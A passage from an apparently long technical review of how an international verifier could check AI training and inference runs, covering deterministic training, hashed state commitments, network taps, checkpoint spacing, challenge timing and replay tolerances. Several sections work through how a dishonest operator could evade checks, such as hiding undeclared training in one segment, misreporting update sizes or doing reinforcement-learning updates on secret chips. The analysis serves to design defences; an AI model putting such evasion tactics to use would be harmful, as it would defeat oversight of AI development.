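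The reference run is a harder test. Its six tensors per layer total about 0.8 PB per step, or 39 GB for each of the 20,000 chips. At 80 to 120 GB/s, hashing them takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, or 4% to 7% of the step. That share would be about twice as large for a model with queries as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Hashing can run alongside the training arithmetic, so the slowdown should be smaller than these figures, but an overhead near 1% is possible only if the two hardly interfere with each other. An overhead that low also depends on GPUs computing Poseidon at the quoted speed, which the paper does not show.

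By comparison, each chip's share of the full state is 1.4 GB. A verifier that is allowed to replay a step on a trusted cluster can check it against a hash of the resulting state and doesn't need the activations. Hashing the activations is worthwhile mainly when the operator refuses to let its weights and data leave its machines, even for a trusted cluster.

### The price of deterministic training

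All exact checks require the same inputs to produce the same bits, which GPUs don't guarantee by default. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which gives 0 in 4-byte arithmetic, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶. During training, many parts of a GPU add their contributions to the same gradient in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run.

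Most operations can be made deterministic with little slowdown. For instance, a GPU can usually compute each sum in a large matrix product within one part of the chip, where the order of additions is already constant. The exception is the backward pass of the attention mechanism, which computes its gradients. Qiang and colleagues report that adding the contributions in a fixed order there can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work so that fewer parts of the GPU stand idle, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster.

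Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the effect on complete training steps, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs:

| Sequence length | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

The slowdown grows with sequence length because attention takes up more of the work, so runs on longer sequences might lose more than 8.2%.

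A newer method may remove most of this slowdown. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) has each part of the GPU round its contribution to a whole number on a scale fixed in advance. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so no part has to wait for another. Across eight sets of model dimensions, the method ran on average at 1.05 times the speed of the fastest non-deterministic software. The time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the usual time, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. The software so far works only on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and Achanta leaves the newer Blackwell chips to future work.

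Large runs have another source of variation, because operators often split single matrix products across several GPUs in a server and then add up the parts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's standard software does not add them deterministically for messages above 128 MB. Settings that make the addition deterministic reduce bandwidth by 64% or 89%. The researchers expect the effect on the whole run to be small, since the chips can calculate while they communicate, but they haven't measured it. They propose writing a dedicated program for the addition.

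Not all of this overhead should be attributed to verification. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that companies are increasingly making deterministic training standard practice because it helps them diagnose unstable runs. If an operator already trains this way, requiring determinism for verification adds no overhead.

### What the six-root design leaves out

The rolling window holds only the BF16 weights, but the step proofs are also supposed to cover the optimizer's update, so the operator has to keep the full state. For 100 steps of a model with 405 billion parameters, the full state with Adam takes about 570 TB, seven times the 81 TB needed for the BF16 weights alone. With Muon and an FP32 average, it takes five times as much space as the weights.

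The extra storage is affordable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price their 81 TB at about $50,000 a year, so seven times as much would cost about $350,000 a year, or 0.35% of a $100 million budget. Writing the data is harder, because the reference run would have to write 3.7 TB/s, near the limit of its hosts' drives, instead of about 0.5 TB/s. The window also limits when the verifier can issue a challenge, since 100 steps of the reference run last only about 12 minutes.

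The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include the reference model and the largest open models of 2026. The operator can describe a dense model's whole calculation in advance, but a mixture-of-experts model chooses which experts process each token using scores it computes along the way. The operator would also have to commit to these choices at every step, prove that the experts with the highest scores were picked, and follow a fixed rule for ties. The amount of proof per step should depend on the number of active parameters, not the total, which would keep the work manageable.

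Reinforcement learning is missing too. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the verifier has to check that those answers came from the committed model, with the committed random numbers, and that the operator scored them as declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks such as mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can score the answers. If another trained model scores them, the verifier also needs a record of that model's training.

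The greatest technical risk is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of only a million parameters and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they missed it. Recent progress has mostly been on other kinds of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But these proofs cover only how a finished checkpoint performs on texts that the auditor chooses, and they leave out the backward pass and the optimizer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable prototype of their design would take about three years.

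### Honest errors

Chips occasionally make mistakes without reporting them, so some steps of an honest run will fail when single steps are replayed and checked exactly. A looser comparison of checkpoints would mostly hide this problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one unreported error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The reference run uses about 21 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 200 to 2,000 errors. If each falls in a different step, between 0.04% and 0.4% of the steps in an honest run will fail.

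A verifier that replays 1% of the steps would therefore find between 2 and 20 mismatches even if the operator did nothing wrong. Under Training Witnesses' current rules, one mismatch is enough to reject the certificate. The verifier needs to allow some mismatches, but a dishonest operator could then pass off a few false steps as hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using statistics to tell the two apart, since real faults should be random or follow known patterns such as overheating, but no such test exists yet. Until one does, exact replay can't reliably expose cheating that affects fewer steps than ordinary hardware errors do.

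### How the two designs compare

| | Training Witnesses | Six-root design |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each step | Fingerprints of weights and optimizer values, hashes of the batch | Six Merkle roots per layer |
| States the operator keeps | Only those in current use | Weights from the last 100 steps |
| What a successful check shows | The step agrees with the declared update program, as far as the fingerprint can tell | The sampled numbers follow from the committed weights, data and description |
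| What the verifier has to trust | Obfuscated software on the operator's machines | The proof system and an independent device on the network |
| Largest test | 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs | Determinism only, with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs |
| Slowdown | Up to 19%, measured | About 2–10%, mostly estimated |

Training Witnesses is much closer to practical use. It works with any update that the operator can export as a closed program, so mixture-of-experts models and Muon should not need a new protocol. However, Liu and Sharma tested only dense models. It may already be good enough for research groups that want to show they didn't train on the test questions. Its dependence on obfuscation is a serious weakness between rival states, because the party with the most to gain from breaking the software fully controls the machines it runs on.

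The six-root design would require less trust and reveal less, but its most important part does not exist yet. If an operator and a verifier can agree on a trusted cluster, they can instead take the ordinary hash of the full state at every step, at about $90,000 for the reference run plus the cost of determinism, and replay selected steps in the cluster at $84 each. This is simpler, but they would still have to get the right states to the cluster in time.

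Outsiders can't use these commitments, or any other transcript, to detect training on undeclared machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also worry that an operator could produce consistent commitments to a computation that never ran on the declared cluster, so their design includes a network recording device that the operator doesn't control.

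## The case for recording traffic outside the operator's control

An operator that makes its own record can deceive a verifier in two ways. Suppose it has registered 20,000 chips and wants to train a forbidden model on them. It could run a permitted training job on other chips, unknown to the verifier, and present that job's transcript as the work of the registered cluster. Every step the verifier replays would pass, because the job really ran, though on different chips. Or the operator could publish no transcript and declare the registered chips idle. Hashes and signatures wouldn't expose either deception.

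Shavit's memory snapshots would expose some of this, but they need locked firmware in every chip. Network cables are easier to monitor, and a large training run can't avoid them. Thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and the finished model has to leave the building or answer requests from outside.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps as the main source of evidence about what an operator's chips did. The taps hash all traffic passing through them. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into a closed facility and show that its declared work produces exactly that traffic. This test would catch an operator that submitted a transcript from other chips or falsely claimed that its chips were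 idle.

Cankaya wants the evidence to be detailed enough to identify every forward pass (one trip of an input through a model), because total compute is little help in telling whether an operator has, for example, deployed an unapproved model. He also wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

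### Taps at the edge of the building

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It sits just inside the point where the encryption used on the internet ends, so that it can read the traffic, and it works as follows:

1. The device hashes the contents of each group of packets entering or leaving.
2. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
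3. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
4. Both sides note the time at which each hash arrives, so the operator can't backdate its record.

With this arrangement, neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made, which matters because nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden circuits. Cankaya also suggests building each tap from several simple devices made by different suppliers. The devices would all compute the same hashes, which would expose any device whose results differed.

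Most of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trades. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Ulyssean built a prototype AI network tap in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026. Nobody has yet tested the full edge design against a determined attacker.

The design also depends on the taps covering every route out of the building. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the cabling, the outer perimeter, and everyone who enters, along with sensors for unexpected radio or sound signals. Even then, an operator could hide some information inside traffic that looks legitimate, which Cankaya and colleagues regard as the main unsolved problem.

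### How much an edge tap records

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the volume for a cluster that serves a language model to customers. They assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 200 million tokens a second in total. In the worst case, every token travels in its own message, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, and the tap makes a separate 32-byte hash for each message. Over a year this gives

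2×10⁸ × 3.15×10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3×10¹⁵ messages

The verifier would have to store about 200 PB of hashes, and the operator about 1,260 PB of data. The operator would need 45,000 drives of 28 TB each, which would cost about €22.5 million at €500 per drive. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The verifier's drives would add about €3.6 million, counting only the bare drives. With the redundancy and servers assumed for checkpoints, the operator's bill would rise to about €63 million, which could take it above 1%.

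In practice the volume should be far smaller. An operator that can regenerate the formatting needs to store only the tokens. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 25 PB a year, which fits on 900 drives costing €450,000. The verifier can shrink its own share by hashing messages in larger groups:

| Messages per hash | Hashes per year | Output to recompute for each challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 PB | 1 token |
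| 100 | 2 PB | 100 tokens |
| 10,000 | 20 TB | 10,000 tokens |
| A month's traffic | under 1 KB | about 520 trillion tokens |

Larger groups make each challenge more work to answer, because the operator has to reproduce every message in the group to get the hash. The operator also needs an index showing which answers went into which hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages of one token each, and the model gives one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. To answer a challenge to the first hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and say where the second answer was cut.

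A training cluster has much less traffic at its edge. If the reference run's checkpoints stay in the building, about 200 TB of text comes in and a 4 TB model goes out. Hashing this traffic costs almost nothing and lets the verifier confirm that the model that left matches the final model in the transcript. But the edge taps don't record the 43 days of computation in between. They can stop an operator from secretly removing the results of a hidden run, if there is no other way out, but they can't detect the run itself.

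### Guessing what a short hash contains

Hashing every message separately would also expose customers' conversations. If each message holds one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possible messages in advance and look up each hash it receives.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a message must be to prevent this. They assume an attacker with one specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin. Such a chip could try every sequence of three tokens in 40 seconds and every sequence of four in about three months, but it would need about 50,000 years to try every sequence of five.

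Real text is easier to guess, because only some words can plausibly follow any other. If the attacker needs to try only the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position, guessing six tokens takes less than an hour and a half, and guessing seven takes about two months. Guessing ten would still take more than 100 million years. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 messages together. Neither should inconvenience customers much, and hashing messages together also reduces the verifier's storage to 2 PB.

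These figures are cautious because a Bitcoin chip can't hash messages of this kind, and a custom chip would probably be 10 to 100 times slower. Today's messages also include details, such as timestamps, that a verifier may not know. But an operator that strips out those details to save storage would make guessing easier.

### Taps between the servers

To record the training itself, the verifier has to tap the cables between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two ways of doing this.

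The stronger option is a physical tap that the verifier owns and installs. It copies the traffic without altering it, puts the contents into a standard order, and hashes them into a Merkle tree. The weaker option is an attested network card, whose own small processor hashes the traffic and signs the result with a key built into the card. The signature shows that the card is genuine and runs approved software.

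Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest such cards for early adopters because operators could use them in existing clusters. But the verifier then has to trust the card's manufacturer and its software. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise want physical taps everywhere in the long run.

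Nobody can store the traffic itself. If each of the reference run's 20,000 chips has a network link of 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s, the links can carry

20,000 × 50 GB/s = 1 PB/s

At that rate, the run would produce about 3,700 EB in 43 days, and the drives to hold it would cost $66 billion. Links are rarely full, but the drives for even a tenth of that traffic would cost $6.6 billion.

The hashes are tiny by comparison. One root per link per step takes up 320 GB over the run, or about $6 of drive space, the same as one hash per chip per step. Guessing isn't a concern here, because each root can cover hundreds of gigabytes of numbers.

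Since the operator has not kept the traffic either, it answers a challenge by repeating the step and regenerating what each chip sent. This requires deterministic training and the full state from just before the step. Taps therefore can't replace checkpoints or a rolling window, but they give the verifier an independent record to check the replay against.

The tapping equipment costs far more than storing the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues price a suitable configurable chip at about $4,000 and calculate that hashing 400 gigabits a second would use about 13% of its circuits. Putting one configurable chip on each link would cost $80 million, nearly twice the cost of the reference run. Spread over four years of use, that is $20 million a year, or about 6% of the $350 million a year that 20,000 chips cost at $2 an hour each. If seven links could share one configurable chip, that figure would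 fall below 1%. These estimates exclude boards, optical parts and installation.

The verifier could also record only some of the links. Cankaya suggests this for training spread over several data centres, in the discussion section of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of his paper. Every fibre would have a passive splitter, and the verifier would switch its recorders between fibres at random, so that the operator never knew which fibres were being recorded. This could also work inside a single data centre. If a hidden job occupied 1,000 of the 20,000 chips, 50 randomly chosen links would include at least one of that job's links 92% of the time. The verifier would still have to challenge the traffic recorded on that link to discover that the declared run couldn't explain it.

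### What the taps can't yet establish

Both kinds of tap capture only the traffic between servers, such as the weights and gradients that chips in different servers share. They miss the data that chips inside a server exchange over their own fast connections, such as the parts of a split matrix product.

This gap isn't large enough to hide a frontier training run. One server with eight chips could do about 1.2×10²² operations in 43 days, or 0.04% of the reference run. A server that secretly did other work would also delay the other servers. But the gap grows as manufacturers connect more chips over internal links, and it matters more for work that each server can do on its own, such as generating text.

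Matching the traffic to the training is harder. The operator's commitments refer to tensors, but the cables carry packets. The networking software cuts each tensor into pieces, adds up partial results from several chips and spreads the pieces over different cables. To compare the two records, both sides need an exact rule for which bytes of which tensor should appear on which cable, and in what order.

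Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose fixing the version and settings of the networking software so that the inputs to a step fully determine what crosses each cable. They call the mapping from tensors to wires the central open engineering problem. The mapping must handle packets that a chip resends after a loss and work that moves to a different server after a failure, or an honest operator's replay won't match the hashes. Until someone solves this, inter-server taps can show when traffic flowed and how much, but not that it belonged to the declared run.

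A simpler approach uses only that coarser information. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes capping how much data can pass between groups of chips, without examining the contents. Chips normally exchange huge gradients during training, but mostly exchange text when a model is answering questions. In the paper's experiments, bandwidth limits distinguished the two. Such a cap can't show whether a training run followed its declared recipe, but it could help enforce a complete ban on training on a cluster.

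### Permitting only inference at first

Some researchers propose that an agreement should begin by limiting monitored chips to inference (running finished models). The verifier would then need a list of permitted models and a record of the cluster's inputs and outputs, but no training transcript. Edge taps could provide the record. The verifier would check an answer by rerunning the listed model on the same input. Every check starts from the same 4 TB of weights, whereas checking a training step requires the full 28 TB training state from that moment.

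There are practical arguments for verifying inference before training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) argues that without verification tools, states would probably have to enforce a pause by shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would let the data centres switch back on. Cankaya, in the online discussion, also favours starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Amodo gives "inference and not training" as an example of a claim its field aims to make provable.

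Inference verification is also closer to being ready. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, but lists verifying training among future research directions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and says they could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. These proofs don't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier still needs taps or some other way to account for the remaining computing time.

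Each training step depends on the state left by the one before. If the operator still has that state, replaying one step of the reference run costs about $84. One critic in the discussion of Cankaya's paper accepted that operators can make inference repeatable but argued that training is much harder, because this dependence allows no cheap spot check. That objection is fair only if the operator no longer has the state.

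Lui (2026) replied to the proposal on 1 December 2026 in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, which warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it. She doesn't dismiss inference-only verification or call for a rush into training verification. She notes growing interest in the inference-only approach, citing *AI 2040*, which proposes verifying inference first and training afterwards. But she observes that verifying training, though arguably more demanding, would allow some training to continue. An agreement that caps the size of training runs can't work with inference-only tools, because they can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

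Reinforcement learning is a problem even for a complete ban on training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that current prototypes would probably be ineffective because much of reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model produces answers and the operator scores them. A developer could generate those answers with 95% of its computing power, all on monitored chips, and calculate the updates with the other 5% in secret data centres. An operator with 20,000 chips would then need to hide only 1,000 of them.

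This objection is strongest against caps on bandwidth, since text needs little of it. A verifier that recomputes answers has a better defence, because each update to the secret copy produces a model that isn't on the permitted list, and its answers won't match those of any listed model. The operator would have to keep generating answers with the old, permitted model, and these would become less useful for training as the secret copy diverged from it. But they would still have some value, and recomputation can't reveal what an operator does with a permitted model's answers after they leave the building.

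## How checkpoint spacing and challenge timing set the cost

Keeping fewer checkpoints saves money on drives but makes each replay cover a longer stretch of training. Berghoff noted this trade-off without putting prices on it. A short calculation at the reference run's prices gives the cheapest spacing and shows that the timing of the verifier's challenges affects the cost more than the spacing does.

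### The cheapest spacing

Suppose the operator has falsified 1% of the segments, and the verifier wants a 99% chance of replaying at least one of them. By the usual sampling formula, this takes 459 replays. The number is the same for long and short segments, so the cost of replaying depends on how long each segment is:

| Checkpoints kept | Steps per segment | Drives | Share of the run replayed | Cost of replays | Total |
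|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | $0.25 million | 92% | $38.6 million | $38.8 million |
| 5,000 | 100 | $2.5 million | 9.2% | $3.9 million | $6.4 million |
| 50,000 | 10 | $25 million | 0.9% | $0.4 million | $25.4 million |
| 500,000 | 1 | $250 million | 0.09% | $0.04 million | $250 million |

The 92% figure is too high because the formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice. If the verifier never draws a segment twice, replaying 300 of the 500 segments is enough, which is still 60% of the run, or $25 million. With 5,000 segments, avoiding repeats only reduces the number of replays from 459 to about 440.

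To find the minimum, let *n* be the number of checkpoints, *s* the price of storing one, *k* the number of replays and *R* the cost of the run. The total is

C(n) = sn + kR/n

which is smallest at

n = √(kR/s) = √(459 × $42 million ÷ $500) ≈ 6,200

This means one checkpoint every 80 steps, or about every ten minutes. Drives then cost $3.1 million and replays another $3.1 million, for a total of $6.2 million, or 15% of the cost of the run. Keeping half or twice as many checkpoints raises this $6.2 million by only 25%. Saving the checkpoints adds little cost, because an operator that follows Epoch AI's rule for recovering from failures already saves one about every 22 steps.

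The minimum total cost is 2√(skR), so it varies with the square root of each price. For example, if drives cost four times as much, the total doubles.

| Assumption changed | Replays | Checkpoints | Total | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 459 | 6,200 | $6.2 million | 15% |
| Half the segments are false | 7 | 770 | $0.8 million | 1.8% |
| 5% are false | 90 | 2,750 | $2.7 million | 6.5% |
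| 0.1% are false | 4,603 | 19,700 | $19.7 million | 47% |
| Storage includes redundancy and servers ($1,400) | 459 | 3,700 | $10.4 million | 25% |
| A chip-hour costs $4 | 459 | 8,800 | $8.8 million | 10% |

The $1,400 figure is more realistic for an archive that must survive drive failures, so checking for 1% falsification after the run would cost about a quarter as much as the training. That is more than the 20% overhead that Shavit expected operators to resist. But he was mainly concerned with runs that use at least twice the permitted computation, and a few replays can catch those if the operator spreads the extra work over the whole run. Advocates of sparse and dense records therefore disagree largely about how small a violation the verifier needs to catch.

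The best spacing also depends on the size of the state. Xia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps in their fine-tuning runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint was only 61 MB and loaded in about a tenth of a second, while replaying one step took about 3.5 seconds. In their cost model, saving every ten steps nearly doubled the replay work, and saving every one or two steps exceeded their 2% limit on time spent writing checkpoints. The reference run's state is about 460,000 times larger, and its best spacing is 16 times wider.

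### Why smaller pieces catch more

A verifier that can replay only 2% of the run is more likely to catch falsification with many short replays than with a few long ones. If the operator falsified one continuous stretch covering 1% of the run, ten replays of 1,000 steps have about a 10% chance of finding it. A hundred replays of 100 steps have a 63% chance, and a thousand replays of ten steps will almost certainly find it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Trusting What You Cannot See* about their system for auditing fine-tuning in the cloud, where smaller blocks give a better chance of detection at a given sampling rate.

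The system divides the work by layer as well as by step. A block might cover four layers over three steps, so that it fits into the limited memory of a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. To check a block on its own, the verifier needs the activations that entered it and the gradients passed back to it, so the provider has to store both at each boundary between blocks.

This suits fine-tuning better than pre-training. In a model with a width of 8,192, the activations and gradients at one boundary take about 3.3 TB for a step of 100 million tokens. Saving them at every step of the reference run would take 1.6 EB, or $29 million of drives, per boundary. A verifier whose trusted cluster can hold the whole model can avoid this expense by dividing the run only by steps.

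### Challenges during the run

The operator can avoid most of the storage if the verifier issues its challenges while the run is still going. The operator publishes a hash of the full state after every step and keeps the states in a rolling window. When the verifier picks a step, the operator saves the state from just before that step. The same 459 checks now repeat one step each, or 0.09% of the run in total, and cost $39,000. A window of 100 full states needs about $50,000 of drives. The challenge has to arrive within about 12 minutes, before the operator overwrites the state.

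These figures leave out the cost of copying every state from the chips, which would be $8.3 million at the speed PyTorch's engineers measured. That is more than the $6.2 million that the cheapest spacing costs when the verifier waits until the end.

Using the recovery checkpoints is a cheaper way to do this. The operator already saves one about every 22 steps, so the verifier can load the last one before the chosen step and train forward from there, for 11.5 steps on average. Running 459 checks this way costs about $440,000, or 1.1% of the run's cost, and requires no extra saves. The deadline can also be much longer, because storing a full day of these checkpoints, about 530 states, takes $260,000 of drives. The checks and drives together cost about $0.7 million, or $1.2 million with redundancy and servers.

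A trusted cluster with 400 chips could keep up with this schedule. It would take about six minutes to repeat a step that takes the reference run 7.5 seconds, so all 459 checks would take about 23 of the run's 43 days, not counting the time to load the states. With 1,000-step segments, they would take more than five years.

For such challenges, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use a separate random seed for each window of training. The verifier would commit to the seed beforehand and reveal it only when the window closes. The operator would then have to answer before a deadline and before deleting the states. With 459 checks spread over 5,000 windows of 100 steps, most windows would receive no challenge, so the seed also has to determine whether a window is challenged.

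If a window lasts 100 steps, the state from its first step is 12 minutes old when the window closes, so the operator has to keep more than 100 states to leave time for the challenge to arrive.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that if the operator can't produce a selected state, the verifier should reject the record rather than draw another step. Otherwise, an operator could hide cheating by claiming to have lost the states that would reveal it. The rule is sound, but it makes an honest operator responsible for every broken drive and network failure, which is another reason to prefer a one-day window to a 12-minute one.

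### The price of asking later

Once the window has passed, the operator has to rebuild the state from an older checkpoint. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, this takes 500 steps of training on average. For 459 challenges, that adds up to as much as 46% of the run, or $19 million. Some of the challenged steps fall between the same two checkpoints, so a verifier can reduce this to about 35%, or $14.5 million, by training through each interval only once, as far as the last challenged step. The software has to be written to share the work like this. The prototype by Xia and colleagues checks each step separately, and it replayed 395 steps to check all 100 steps of a run.

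Closer checkpoints help here too. Since the verifier can stop at the chosen step, it replays only half a segment on average, and the best number of checkpoints falls to about 4,400. The total is then $4.4 million instead of $6.2 million. The alternatives for 459 checks compare as follows, counting only bare drives and replays:

| Method | Full states kept | Drives | Share of the run replayed | Cost of replays |
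|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole segments, after the run | 6,200 | $3.1 million | 7.4% | $3.1 million |
| Single steps, after the run, checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 500 | $0.25 million | 35–46% | $14.5–19 million |
| Single steps, after the run, cheapest spacing | 4,400 | $2.2 million | 5.2% | $2.2 million |
| Single steps, within a day, using recovery checkpoints | 530 | $0.26 million | 1.1% | $0.44 million |
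| Single steps, within 12 minutes, every state saved | 100 | $0.05 million | 0.09% | $0.04 million, plus up to $8.3 million for copying |

Challenges during the run can't help if a suspicion arises later, for instance when an employee reports a hidden dataset a year after training. The verifier would then want to examine a particular part of the run, which is possible only with stored checkpoints. This takes far fewer replays than the 459 needed when segments are chosen at random, and repeating one 1,000-step segment costs $84,000. An operator could therefore combine challenges during the run with sparse checkpoints kept for longer. The extra drives would cost about $0.25 million.

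A long replay is also more likely to catch a false step, because the verifier recomputes every step from the checkpoint to the chosen step and can compare each result with its published hash. This gives it a 35% chance of finding a single false step anywhere in the run, compared with 0.09% for 459 single-step checks.

### Falsification packed into one segment

Suppose an operator trains on 5,000 undeclared batches, equal to 1% of the reference run. If it substitutes them for declared batches at evenly spaced steps, about four in five of the 80-step segments contain one, and exact replays of two segments will probably find the fraud. If it substitutes them at consecutive steps, only about 1% of the segments contain any, and the verifier needs the 459 replays.

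The operator does best by hiding all 5,000 extra steps inside one segment that it declares as an ordinary 80 steps. Only one of the 6,200 records is then false, and 459 replays have a 7.4% chance of finding it. The chance of finding a lone false record equals the share of records that the verifier checks. Xia and colleagues give the same result for a short run, where a verifier needs 180 checks for a 90% chance of selecting the one false step among 200.

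Dense records don't protect against this. An operator could present the 5,000 extra steps as a single step, and 459 random checks among 500,000 steps would almost always miss it. Single-step checks take little compute because they replay very little of the run, so the verifier needs another way to detect a record that hides too much work.

If the operator publishes the hashes during the run, outsiders can check when each one appeared. At 7.5 seconds per step, 5,000 hidden steps on the same chips would delay the next hash by about ten hours. If the operator published the hashes only after the run, it could invent the timestamps. There would also be no delay if the operator did the extra training on undeclared chips and copied the result into the declared run, but the weights would still move unusually far at that point.

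A verifier with access to the checkpoints can look for such jumps and replay those segments. Berghoff points out that the operator might then alter the neighbouring checkpoints too, so that the movement looks gradual. This requires more false records, so random checks are more likely to find one. If the operator spread the jump over ten of the 6,200 segments, replaying 459 segments at random would find at least one of the ten just over half the time.

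A verifier with only hashes can't measure the movement and must rely on the update sizes the operator reports. Xia and colleagues tested how misleading such reports can be. In a 200-step run with five false steps, they replaced the reported figures for those steps with ordinary-looking ones. An audit that favoured unusual steps then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of selecting a false one, compared with 74 for a purely random audit. False reporting is still risky for the operator, because replaying the step exposes it. In another test, a random audit caught the operator reporting an update of size zero when the replay gave 0.085.

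### Linking the end of one segment to the start of the next

An operator could also try to hide training between segments. For example, segment 37 could end in one state and segment 38 could start from another, with a week of undeclared training in between. Every segment would still pass a replay.

To prevent this, the end state of each segment must have the same hash as the start state of the next. The verifier can check every join by comparing hashes, without loading any checkpoints. Liu and Sharma apply this check to the fingerprints before and after each step, and Jin and colleagues apply it to the edges of their blocks. The first segment must also begin with the declared starting weights, and the last must end with the finished model.

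With these links, any undeclared change to the model has to fall inside a segment, where a replay can detect it. Without them, even replaying every segment would not prove that the segments form a single run. But the links don't make the segment containing the change easier to find, because later segments still pass a replay.

### What a replay needs besides the state

The weights, optimizer values and data are not enough to repeat a segment exactly. The lists in Berghoff, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and Xia and colleagues overlap a good deal, and together they include the following:

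| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the training code, libraries and GPU programs, and the chip model | Each can change the order of additions or the rounding |
| Number formats and rounding rules | The same calculation in another format gives different bits |
| Parallel layout: how the run divides the weights and each batch among the chips, and the order in which it adds their results | Adding the same numbers in another order can change the sum |
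| Random seeds and the current state of each random-number generator | They determine the shuffling of the data and any random choices within a step |
| Position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule | A resumed run would otherwise use the wrong batch or step size |
| Settings that change during training, such as the factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero | Their current value depends on earlier steps |

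These details take up little space. Even 10 KB for each of the 20,000 chips would add only 200 MB to a 28 TB checkpoint. The operator can store the software once and record changes as they happen. The reference run would have about 410 failures, and the operator has to log every restart that moves work to different chips or changes the layout.

The record must commit to details such as the training specification and the batch, along with the states. When Xia and colleagues removed the hash of the specification from their design, an operator could swap the base model undetected, and when they removed the hash of the batch, the operator could train on data it had never committed to.

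The original run's parallel layout is hard to reproduce on a small trusted cluster. If 400 chips repeat a step that originally ran on 20,000, each has to do the work of 50 chips in turn and add the partial results in the original order. The prototype by Xia and colleagues sidesteps this problem by requiring the same type of chip and the same software for training and replay.

### When the replay is not exact

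Shavit notes that when a replay can't reproduce every bit, the tolerance must depend on both the hardware noise and the number of steps in the segment.

As a rough estimate, if each step adds an independent rounding error of size *e*, two honest runs will be about *e*√*k* apart after *k* steps. The tolerance for a 1,000-step segment then has to be about 3.5 times as wide as for an 80-step segment. If the errors all push in the same direction, it has to be 12.5 times as wide, and if training amplifies earlier differences, the gap can grow even faster. The operator and verifier would have to measure how fast the gap grows on the actual model.

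A wide tolerance makes a single false step easier to hide. In the simple model, the operator can hide a false step whose effect is up to about 32 times the rounding error of one step in a 1,000-step segment, but only about nine times in an 80-step segment. A small bias applied at every step is easier to detect in a long segment, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, *k*, while the rounding error grows only with the square root of *k*.

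Xia and colleagues reject any tolerance, because an operator can repeatedly use a little of the permitted difference until the model has shifted noticeably. Linking the segments doesn't prevent this, because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already includes the earlier shifts, so the verifier never sees their sum.

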